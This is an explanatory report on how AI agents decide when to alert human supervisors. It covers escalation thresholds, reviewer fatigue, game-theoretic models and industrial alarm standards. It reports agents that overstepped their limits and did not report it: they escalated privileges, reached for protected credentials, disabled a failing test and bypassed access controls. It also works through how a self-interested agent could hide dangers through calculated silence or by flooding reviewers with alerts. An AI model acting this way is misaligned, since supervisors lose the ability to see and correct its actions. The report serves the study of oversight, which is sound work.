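# Risks of letting an AI agent decide when its human supervisors are alerted

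## What it means for an agent to control its own alerts

AI agents are systems in which a language model plans a task, carries it out with software tools and adjusts to the results, often with nobody watching. Whether a person hears of trouble depends in large part on whether the agent stops and alerts one. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) locked a software package's source folder so that only the machine's administrator could change it, then asked an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model to fix a bug in the package. By its fifth step, the agent had tried an edit and failed, looked up who owned the folder, and tried unsuccessfully to change the permissions. This was enough to establish that only a person with higher privileges could help. The agent still continued until its budget of 80 steps ran out, retrying the edit, trying to gain administrator rights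 and read protected credentials, and disabling the failing test. It could have ended the task at any step and reported its work as unverified. In another run on the same package, the same model had a tool for calling a person and did ask for write access to the folder, but only at step 43.

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, which means it works out how to reach a goal instead of following a fixed script. The supervisor is the person who answers for the agent's work and can stop or correct it. An alert is any message meant to make the supervisor look or decide. It may be a passing notice or an approval prompt, which is a request for a person's permission before the agent takes a specific action. Escalation goes further than notifying because the agent hands a decision or a problem to the supervisor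 instead of acting alone.

An escalation policy is the rule that determines what an agent escalates, when, to whom and in what words. It may be unwritten. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that every action an agent takes contains an implicit escalation decision. An agent that calls a tool or commits a change has chosen not to ask. An agent with no instructions about contacting people therefore still has an escalation policy, and its operators will learn that policy only by testing it.

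### The parts of a policy

In an example from Anthropic, Claude is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap and might pause to ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Asking that question involves several separate decisions, and an agent may control all or only some of them.

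The trigger is the kind of event that may call for an alert, such as the rejected charge here or, in other cases, a deletion, a payment or a doubt about what the user meant. The threshold is how strong the trigger has to be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several triggers in one rule, under which the agent escalates if the estimated chance of success falls below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. Anyone can check afterwards whether a payment exceeded the limit, but an estimated chance of success is harder to check. If the agent makes that estimate, it controls the alert even when people have set the threshold, because a slightly higher estimate is enough to prevent the alert.

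The right threshold depends on how bad mistakes are. If a wrong action is four times as bad as taking up a person's time with a review, then according to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The eight language models they tested behaved as though their thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. Models at the upper end escalated most decisions even when the prediction was close to certain.

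An alert can be correct and still come too late to be useful. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human staff who stepped in before the system's trigger fired could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. Stepping in after frustration had built up did much less to restore service quality. The two groups of chats may have differed in difficulty, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

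The wording of an alert shapes what the supervisor thinks they are deciding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, notes that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In an experiment with human reviewers, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing the relevant evidence at all. Stating the consequence as well was associated with a further drop, though with wide uncertainty, and a confident but mistaken summary might mislead reviewers more than a bare log would. An accurate message can also leave out information the supervisor needs. The tickets that Chen and colleagues collected almost always named the obstacle,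 but 35.7% of them only partly described what the agent had already done and checked, which the next person needs to know to take over.

An alert also needs a recipient who can act on it. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one agent that saw a private key in some logs and posted a call for urgent containment to a message board that the agents had set up among themselves.

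Suppression keeps an alert from reaching a person. Suppose the company in the expense example flags every claim over $100. An agent that can edit that rule could raise the limit. Even without that access, it could split a $180 bill into two $90 claims. People suppress alerts as well. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 file reports. In some of these, users had switched on "YOLO mode", which lets every action through without a prompt, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

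### Who makes the decision

The agent may decide any of these parts itself, as Claude does when it pauses over the hotel charge. People may instead write a fixed rule. In Anthropic's example, the rule would flag every expense over a hundred dollars and would sit in the harness, the set of instructions and guardrails under which the model runs. Or a separate system may watch the agent and decide for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a policy engine that compares the agent's plan with a risk threshold. If the plan exceeds the threshold, the engine suspends the agent, sends a summary to a human approver, and lets work resume only after that person answers.

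The agent knows the most about the task because it has read every file and error message along the way, but its own conduct is what's in question. A fixed rule, such as flagging every expense claim over $100, is consistent and easy to audit, but it will flag nearly every hotel bill and miss a false claim for $90. A separate system can consider context without relying on the agent's judgement of itself, although it has only the information it receives and makes mistakes of its own.

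Actual designs tend to mix these arrangements. Chen and colleagues tested a rule-based monitor that looked for patterns in the output of the agent's tools, such as a denied edit, administrator ownership and a refused permission change, all on the same folder. When the pattern appeared, the monitor reminded the agent to review what work it could still do and offered it a partly completed ticket, but the agent still chose whether to send it. OpenAI's Operator, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses as an example, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The confirmation rule still depends on someone recognising that an action is consequential, and if the model does this, the rule leaves more to the agent's discretion than it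 appears to.

### Too few alerts, too many, and why

An agent under-alerts when it stays silent about something its supervisor should know, or reports it too late or too mildly. This can happen without an attacker. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested several agent systems with ordinary obstacles such as missing files and dead web pages. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agents did something unsafe in response, such as probing systems outside the task or bypassing access controls, and half of the time they did not report it to the user.

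Over-alerting means sending so many needless alerts that the supervisor can no longer pick out those that matter. It usually leads to alert fatigue, in which a person responds less to alerts after receiving many that needed no action. This decline can be hard to see from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an overloaded review process may have stopped providing real scrutiny long before it misses any particular failure. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for sending human reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. This reduces the reviewers' workload but makes oversight depend more on whoever judges impact and uncertainty.

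Either distortion can arise from honest error if an agent is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. An overconfident agent acts when it should ask, while an underconfident one hands over decisions it could have made. A single model can do both. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini put its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. Yet its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one set of loan decisions and 27 too high for one set of judgements about toxic comments. Other things being equal, such an agent would alert its supervisor too often about loans and too rarely about comments.

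An agent's habits can also come from what its developers or operators reward. Chen and colleagues attribute their agents' persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. Their experiment varied the agents' tools but not their training, so this explanation remains a plausible conjecture. One of their results does fit it. When they added a tool for calling a person, with instructions that made handing over an acceptable ending, the share of runs that used up the whole budget on an obstacle only outsiders could clear fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. However, the same change led ten runs to hand over after a temporary fault that further tries would have cleared.

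Training can also reward asking. Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause, and it reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Too strong a reward for asking would produce an agent that asks about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test from the company Scale AI, guards against this by scoring agents on the harmonic mean of the share of their questions that address a real gap in the instructions and the share of real gaps they ask about. Unnecessary questions reduce the first share and so lower the score. Training on a reward of this kind improved both a model's questions and its success at the tasks, which is fair evidence that rewards shape when an agent escalates. Once an agent is deployed, its supervisors' incentives matter too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the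 Loop* (2026) advises against letting people supervise an agent whose output benefits them, because they have a reason not to intervene.

Deliberate manipulation may come from an outsider who works through the agent, typically by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent will read (prompt injection). Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe attackers who flood reviewers with minor alerts so that a harmful action goes unnoticed, who keep each step below the detection threshold, or who have the agent feign certainty to win a person's trust. Their analysis is mostly theoretical and is not based on extensive attacks against working systems. An agent with its own aims could use the same tactics without an outsider. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking one possible sign of this, which is whether an agent's output becomes more confident,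 easier to skim or longer as its user tires. Even a clear correlation would not show whether the agent was adapting to weaker oversight or encouraging it.

The same pattern of alerts can have different causes. If an agent sends no alerts for a week, it may be overconfident, its training may have favoured finishing tasks over asking questions, or someone may have planted an instruction to keep quiet. The alert log would be empty in all three cases. A stream of trivial alerts could come from an underconfident model, a reward for asking, or an attacker generating meaningless alerts. These causes need different remedies, since better calibration, for example, would not stop an attacker.

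In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues had some 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. An AI classifier found between three and six instances of an agent considering whether to tell a human about the misconduct, and none in which an agent tried. One agent judged that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one, and some treated the message board as sufficient authority. This looks more like agents lacking the role and the tools to report than a plan to keep supervisors uninformed. But the evidence is weak, because it rests on a handful of instances summarised by another AI model, and most of the agents never raised the question in their reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where two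 of the three investigators work, has called on AI companies to examine the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them.

### A day of 1,000 actions

A numerical example shows how needless alerts do harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which need a person's attention, and its supervisor can examine 50 alerts a day. Policy A flags 90% of those 10 actions and 10% of the other 990. Policy B flags 70% of the 10 and 2% of the rest.

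| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needing a person that the policy flags | 9 | 7 |
| Other actions that it flags | 99 | about 20 |
| Alerts per day | 108 | about 27 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 26% |
| Dangers the supervisor sees, examining at most 50 alerts | about 4 | 7 |

Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest rate of false alerts produces more false alerts than real ones. Under B, the supervisor reads every alert and sees all 7 dangerous actions that the policy caught. Under A, a random 50 of the 108 alerts will contain about 4 of the 9 dangerous actions caught, and the other 5 will be among the 58 unread alerts. The supervisor would have to read 84 alerts a day under A to see as many dangerous actions as under B. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against relying on overall accuracy in any setting where most actions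 are benign. Here, a policy that never sent an alert would be right about 990 actions in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor picks alerts at random and judges each one correctly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a supervisor whose attention fades as the load grows, and such a supervisor would do worse under A than the table shows. Sorting the alerts by seriousness could help A a great deal, since all 9 real ones might then fall within the first 50, but if the agent assigns the seriousness, the supervisor is again relying on the agent. A also looks more vigilant in the record, because 9 of the 10 dangers were flagged. An intruder working through the agent could therefore hide dangers by adding alerts, and the log would still show each hidden danger as reported.

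## Mathematical models of when to alert and when to stay silent

In the 1,000-action example, somebody had already chosen the alert policy. Mathematical models address which policy an agent should follow, and which it would follow if its interests differed from its supervisor's. The simplest models assume that the agent wants what the supervisor wants and that the supervisor, when called, always decides correctly.

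### The price of a mistake against the price of a review

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider an agent that has made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and must either act on it or hand the decision to a person. Handing over costs c, the value of the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and w if it is wrong, with w larger than c. When the prediction has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × w on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

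c < (1 − p) × w, which is the same as p < 1 − c/w.

If a mistake is four times as bad as a review, c/w is one quarter, which gives the 75% threshold mentioned earlier. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should act, because the expected loss from acting is equivalent to 0.4 of a review. At 60%, that loss rises to 1.6 reviews, so the agent should ask. Acting and asking have equal expected losses at exactly 75%, and this is the core of the proof that no other threshold does as well. A higher threshold would make the agent ask in some cases where acting has the lower expected loss, and a lower threshold would make it act in some cases where asking does.

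The agent has only an estimate of p, however, and the estimate may be biased. If it is always ten percentage points too high, an agent that acts whenever its estimate reaches 75% will act when its true chance of being right is only 65%. In general, a bias of μ moves the effective threshold from 1 − c/w to 1 − c/w − μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

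The loss from overconfidence rises slowly at first, because a wrong choice between acting and asking does almost no harm when p is close to the threshold and more when it is further away. If the agent's cases are spread evenly over all values of p, and a mistake is as bad as four reviews, a ten-point bias wastes the equivalent of 2 reviews per 100 decisions and a twenty-point bias wastes 8. Moderate overconfidence looks tolerable here only because mistakes are assumed to be fairly minor. If a mistake is as bad as 10,000 reviews, the threshold is 99.99%. An agent that is overconfident by a single point will then act when its true chance of being right is 99%, which does as much harm on average as 100 reviews, when a single review would have been enough. Nobody is likely to calibrate an agent to a hundredth of a percentage point, so for such actions a fixed rule of always asking is safer than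 a threshold on the agent's confidence.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real decisions are often more complex than yes or no, and that the costs may be uncertain. Their model also leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) includes these mistakes in its analysis of a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger one. If a review costs c, a mistake costs w, and the reviewer is right with probability q, escalating has an expected cost of c + (1 − q) × w. The model should then escalate when its confidence is below q − c/w. If a mistake costs as much as four reviews, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time lowers this threshold from 75% to 65%, and one who is right 60% of the time lowers it to 35%.

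Shaikh's reviewer is a program, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. With the 60% reviewer, an agent that expects to be wrong more often than right (p = 40%) should still act alone, because asking would be even worse. In practice, the agent could often stop instead, but both models omit that option.

The small model in Shaikh's account also decides when to request a review. As it works, it gathers evidence about its chances of success. Waiting can help because the next piece of evidence may make a review unnecessary, even though the model's confidence is not expected to rise on average. Each further step uses only computing time, and only mistakes in the final answer count. An agent that edits live files while deciding whether to request a review could do the damage before it makes the request, which would reduce or cancel the value of waiting.

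### A reviewer who tires

Shaikh's reviewer is equally reliable on the first case and the hundredth. In Turan's simulation, reliability depends on how many alerts the reviewer has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The share of dangers caught then falls to 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Between the 25th and 65th reviews, each needless alert lowers the reviewer's reliability on later alerts by two percentage points.

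Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. A mixture of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a cutoff went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore go ahead if its score was too low or if a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the cutoff means fewer dangerous actions miss review, but it gives the reviewer more to check.

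| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions escalated at the best cutoff | Dangerous actions that get through at the best cutoff | Dangerous actions that get through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse than the best cutoff in every row. But even the best cutoff sends 80 of the 125 actions to a reviewer who can reliably handle 25, because the scorer separates dangerous actions from safe ones so poorly. Catching every dangerous action required flagging nearly every safe one too. On this evidence, a better scorer would help the tired reviewer more than a stricter limit on alerts.

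Turan simulated one small set of actions and assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. Turan says the main finding follows from that assumption, because if reviewers get worse with load, some level of alerting will be too much. The percentages are less reliable than the general shape. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers with rest, and two thirds of the actions are dangerous, compared with 1% in the earlier example of a day's work. The order of the actions also affects the results. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, about 52% of them would get through under the formula at full escalation with a capacity of 25, whereas Turan reports 57%.

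### The Oversight Game

These models specify what a cooperative agent should do, but they do not settle whether an agent that learns from rewards would learn to do it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a game in which an agent and a human choose simultaneously at each step. The agent can *play*, which means carrying out its next action, or *ask*. The human can *trust* or *oversee*. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent plays, the action goes ahead even if the human oversees.

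Overman and Bayati chose this last rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. Safety then depends entirely on whether the agent chooses to ask.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the human does not lose if, in a given situation, the agent gains by taking more autonomy, that is, by switching from asking to playing. The first is that the game is a *potential game*, meaning there is a single shared score such that whenever either player changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the score. The second, the *ask-burden* condition, is that the part of the human's payoff outside the shared score does not fall when the agent makes the switch. The result follows because the agent's gain equals the rise in the shared score, and the human's payoff changes by the same amount plus the change in the part outside the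 score, which the ask-burden condition keeps at zero or above.

That remainder is the human's gain minus the agent's gain. The ask-burden condition therefore amounts to assuming that the human benefits at least as much as the agent whenever the agent stops asking, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem is more useful as a specification than as reassurance, and Overman and Bayati present its conditions as properties for a designer to build into the system.

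A simple example shows what the conditions exclude. Suppose the human can respond to a question only by allowing the action or shutting the agent down, and a shutdown is worth 0 to both. The human oversees half the time, and each question lowers the human's payoff by 1. The action is worth 5 to the agent and −10 to the human. If the agent asks, the expected payoffs are 2.5 for the agent and −6 for the human. If it acts without asking, they are 5 and −10. The agent therefore gains 2.5 by not asking, while the human loses 4.

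Overman and Bayati rule this out for their shutdown version of the game by requiring the outcome to be worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. This excludes the kind of agent that a supervisor would worry about. The potential-game condition is stricter still. Suppose a single decision is worth a to the agent and h to the human, and the agent starts by playing while the human trusts. The agent switches to asking, the human switches to overseeing, the agent goes back to playing, and the human goes back to trusting. The shared score must end where it began, so the changes in payoff for whoever moves must add up to zero. These changes are 0, −h, a and 0, so a must equal h. Overman and Bayati describe the shutdown version as meeting both conditions, but for a single decision it does so only if the two players value the outcome equally and differ only over the cost of questions.

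The ask-burden condition can also fail even when the agent and its supervisor agree about every action. A supervisor may learn from an agent's questions how it works and where it tends to go wrong. If the supervisor values that knowledge and the agent does not, the agent may stop asking too soon.

The surest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one that subtracts a large amount for any unsafe action and a small amount for each question and each act of oversight. The theorem then holds trivially, since what benefits one player benefits the other by the same amount. But somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. If they omit an unsafe action, the agent loses no reward for taking it but still loses some for asking about it, so it learns not to ask.

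The guarantee weakens quickly if the rewards are only nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) from a switch that benefits the agent, where the discount factor γ sets how much the future counts. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is 40 points, compared with a penalty of 50 for entering lava in Overman and Bayati's grid-based simulation. The 40-point loss is a worst case, and when they gave the players unequal costs in the simulation, the pair still learned to avoid every hazard.

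They also trained two language models to play the game on tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. The second model played the human and was trained on the same reward, so the result shows that two programs can learn to coordinate. A real person has other interests and limited attention, and the game represents that limit only as a fixed penalty.

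### An agent with its own aims

An agent whose interests differ from its supervisor's can do better than staying silent about everything. The standard analysis, from economics, is *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report every result honestly but decides how to investigate. If the investigation reveals everything, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An implicated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

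The prosecutor's only constraint is that the judge's beliefs, averaged over the possible results, must equal the original 30%, so results that lower the judge's suspicion have to be balanced by results that raise it. Within that limit, the prosecutor can maximise how often the judge is just suspicious enough to convict.

An agent that prefers to work undisturbed can use the same method in reverse. Suppose that 10% of its tasks involve a danger that only it can see. The supervisor steps in whenever the risk is 5% or more, which is the right threshold if missing a danger is 20 times as bad as stepping in. Without any reports, the supervisor would step in every time. Now suppose the agent never alerts in safe tasks and stays silent in 47% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, it is silent in 900 safe and 47 dangerous ones. The risk after silence is 47/947, or 4.96%, so the supervisor does not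 step in.

| Out of 1,000 tasks | No reports | An alert for every danger | Silence in 47% of dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 0 | 100 | 53 |
| Times the supervisor steps in | 1,000 | 100 | 53 |
| Dangers missed | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Cost to the supervisor, counting 1 for stepping in and 20 for a missed danger | 1,000 | 100 | 993 |

Given what the agent reveals, the supervisor is right to leave it alone when it stays silent, though this is only slightly better than the alternative. Honest alerts would have cut the supervisor's losses by 90%, while the agent's policy cuts them by less than 1%. Because every alert is genuine, a supervisor who judged the agent by its false alarms would find no fault with it.

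When silence leaves the risk at the supervisor's limit of 5%, the agent can hide 9 in 19 dangers, or 47.4%. Lowering the limit to 1% reduces that share to about 9%. In general, if the prior risk is d and the supervisor's limit is t, the share is t(1 − d) / (d(1 − t)). The rarer the danger, the larger the share the agent can hide. If the prior risk is already below the limit, the formula gives more than 100%, and the agent never has to alert.

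Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same approach to misaligned AI. In their model, a human tries to guess a string of ones and zeros, and an AI that can see the string wants the human to guess as many ones as possible. They prove that if the AI chooses, from the strategies that are best for itself, the one that is best for the human, the human's score is at most 1.5 times the score without the AI's help. They also construct an example with a six-digit string in which the improvement is about 26%, so a self-interested AI can still be worth listening to. These figures don't carry over from the guessing task to alerts, but the supervisor's tiny saving in the example above is consistent with them.

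### If the agent cannot commit

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender chooses a policy in advance, the receiver knows it, and the sender cannot depart from it afterwards. Without that commitment, the agent would not keep to the 47% policy. Whenever it meets a danger that it is supposed to report, an alert would certainly bring in the supervisor and silence would not, so the agent does better to say nothing. A supervisor who foresees this learns nothing from silence, still puts the risk at 10%, and steps in every time. The agent therefore loses all 947 undisturbed tasks, while the supervisor loses almost nothing because the policy was worth so little.

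Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender that can commit to a policy gains at least as much as it could through any other form of communication with the same receiver. Their result sets an upper limit on manipulation, but only if the receiver correctly understands the sender's policy. A supervisor who wrongly believes the agent is honest will take silence as proof of safety, so the agent could hide all 100 dangers.

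Partial commitment may be enough for the agent. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses reports that follow the announced rule only some of the time. In its example, a country's leader sometimes influences a central bank's report, and the firm that reads the report cannot tell whether this has happened. In the alert example, an agent that kept to its policy 80% of the time and hid every danger otherwise could announce that it would conceal 34% of dangers, and the overall concealment rate would still be 47%. Silence would lose its value to the agent only if the policy bound the agent less than about 53% of the time.

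It is debatable whether a trained language model is committed in this sense. Its developers fix its weights before deployment, and others can test how it behaves, which is a little like announcing a policy. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human ratings shapes a model's words into a persuasive signal, because raters reward answers that make them believe the model has followed instructions. This could plausibly explain how a signal becomes persuasive without any intention to deceive. But it does not establish that the supervisor knows the policy, and a model with fixed weights can still behave differently in situations that nobody tested.

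According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender that makes no promise about which test results it will disclose can still achieve the full persuasion outcome if the receiver can verify the results and responds to no disclosure with the action the sender likes least. For an agent, this would mean that the supervisor steps in unless the agent produces evidence of safety. This outcome still favours the agent if it may choose the test, because it can pick one that 47% of dangerous tasks pass and report every result truthfully. The supervisor can remove this advantage by choosing a test that no dangerous task passes. The agent will then submit a pass whenever it has one, so a missing result will reveal the danger.

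### Banks that cry wolf

Persuasion explains why an agent might alert too little, while *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains how a well-meaning reporter can be driven to alert too much. The paper presents an economic model of banks that watch for money laundering and report suspicious transfers to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. A bank pays a fine if investigators prove that a transfer it did not report was laundering, but it pays no fine for reporting a legal one. The bank is never certain about a transfer, a short report cannot convey everything it knows, and nobody can later reconstruct what it knew at the time.

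The following figures are illustrative and simplify the model by holding the government's effort constant. Of 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering. The bank sees a warning sign in 80 of these and in 180 of the 900 legal transfers. Of these 260 suspicious transfers, 31% are laundering, compared with 2.7% of the other 740. A report costs the bank 1, and investigators uncover half of any unreported laundering. If the fine is 20, failing to report a suspicious transfer costs the bank about 3 on average, and failing to report an unsuspicious one costs about 0.3, so the bank reports only the 260 suspicious transfers. If the fine is 100, failing to report an unsuspicious transfer costs about 1.35 on average, so the bank reports all 1,000. The reports then no longer help the government narrow its search, because 10% of the reported transfers are laundering, the same share as among all transfers.

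The higher fine was meant to produce information, but it makes the bank's reports uninformative. Takáts explains that banks in this model are honest informants, so harsh penalties that might deter a criminal instead lead them to report things they do not believe. The remedies are a lower fine or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 1 would double the cost of reporting, and the bank would then report everything only if the fine exceeded 148.

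Takáts also concludes that the best fine is lower when laundering is more harmful. Greater harm justifies more investigation, which already makes a bank more likely to be fined for failing to report. Raising the fine as well pushes the bank towards reporting everything. Governments and companies may find this hard to accept, because heavier penalties are the natural response to greater harm.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts notes that American fines and reports both rose over the preceding decade while prosecutions for laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. Prosecutions can fall for other reasons, so this is suggestive at best. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after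 an inspection, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This suggests that greater pressure to report does not always produce noise, and that inspecting how a bank works may have a different effect from fining it for each case it misses.

An AI agent that follows the threshold 1 − c/w weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of a review. If its training penalises missed alerts but puts no penalty on alerting, its c is zero and its threshold rises to 100%, so it will escalate whenever it has any doubt. Penalising each alert makes c positive, and HiL-Bench's scoring similarly marks agents down for needless questions. If reviewers tire as Turan assumes, the penalty should also grow with their workload, because each extra alert makes them less reliable on the next.

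Two of Takáts's assumptions fit agents less well than banks. An agent can attach its evidence and a degree of urgency to an alert, and its operators can keep logs that show what it knew at the time. Both differences should make empty alerts easier to discourage. But attached evidence helps only if somebody reads it, and a supervisor with 1,000 alerts may read only the headlines.

### Flooding as an attack

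Narajala and Narayan list the flooding of reviewers among their nine main threats to AI agents, calling it "oversight saturation attacks". They classify it as a denial of service, the security term for disabling a system by overwhelming it. They rate such attacks as highly likely, severe in effect and moderately hard to detect, and they rate attacks that evade oversight by staying below its thresholds as extremely hard to detect. The difference in detectability is plausible because a flood of alerts is visible, but the ratings, like the rest of their analysis, are theoretical.

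Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, includes human supervisors' understanding among the things an attacker can target, alongside an agent's instructions, evidence and authority. Dykstra also warns that an agent told to reduce the volume of alerts may suppress noisy signals that matter. Turan's simulation also includes a flooding attack, and a policy that escalated fewer routine actions delayed when the reviewer began to approve harmful ones but did not prevent it.

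An agent that wanted to be left alone could also gain from flooding its supervisor with pointless alerts before staying silent about some real dangers. In the persuasion example, the agent could hide 47% of dangers from a supervisor who stepped in when the risk reached 5%. If weeks of pointless alerts raised that threshold to 8%, the agent could hide 78% under the same formula.

### What each model assumes

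| Model | Agent's aim | Supervisor | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | Same as the supervisor's | Always right and never tired | Yes-or-no decisions with known, fixed costs |
| Fallible reviewer | Same as the supervisor's | Right at a constant rate | Waiting costs only computing time |
| Tiring reviewer | None; a scorer applies a cutoff | Perfect up to a limit, then worse with every alert | The shape of the fatigue curve |
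| Oversight Game | Tied to the human's through a shared score | Chooses when to oversee but cannot stop an agent that plays | The human gains at least as much as the agent when questions stop |
| Persuasion | To avoid intervention | Fully rational and aware of the agent's policy | The agent keeps to its policy |
| Crying wolf | To avoid fines at the least cost | Sees only whether there is a report | Penalties apply only to missed reports |

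None of these models includes both an agent with its own aims and a supervisor who tires, although real supervision might involve both. The 78% estimate draws on two of the models but is not a result of either.

The persuasion model relies on the strongest assumption about the supervisor, which is that they know how often the agent hides a danger. The supervisor cannot learn this from the alerts, because all of them are genuine in the example, so they have to check tasks in which the agent stayed silent. If 4.96% of those tasks are dangerous, a thorough check of 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous task. This works only if the check reveals any danger present and the agent cannot predict which tasks the supervisor will choose.

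## Industrial alarm standards and the accidents behind them

In the models above, an agent weighs each alert as it comes up. In refineries, chemical plants and power stations, engineers decide beforehand which conditions will sound an alarm, write down why, and change the list only through a formal procedure. Industry adopted this practice after computers had made alarms very easy to add. Until the 1970s, according to *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by the control-system supplier ABB, every alarm took up panel space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it. On a modern system, an engineer can add one with a click. Metzger, in *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2*, reports that the number of alarms an operator must handle has grown from a few hundred to many hundreds or thousands.

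### What counts as an alarm

Three documents set out how process plants should manage alarms. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), IEC 62682 is the international standard based on it, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Both standards separate requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). EEMUA 191 has no mandatory requirements, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it, as ABB notes. According to Slaugenhaupt's *Should there be fewer alarms, more alarms, or just the right number*, American regulators and accident investigators use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark, which gives it more force than a voluntary document would usually have.

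The current international standard is the second edition of IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), and the current guide is the fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The status of the American standard is less clear. ISA issued it in 2009, revised it in 2016, and later announced that committee members were beginning a third revision. One reseller lists ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) as current, while the American National Standards Institute's web store labels the same edition "Historical". The label may mean that a successor exists, or only that the institute's approval has lapsed. Older editions also remain in use. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the 2015 British version of the IEC standard and the third edition of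 the EEMUA guide (EEMUA 191).

Under both standards, an alarm is a sound or visible sign that tells the operator about an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The third edition of EEMUA 191 left the response out of its definition, although it told reviewers to make sure every alarm had one. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) says the fourth edition aligns the guide's terminology with the standards.

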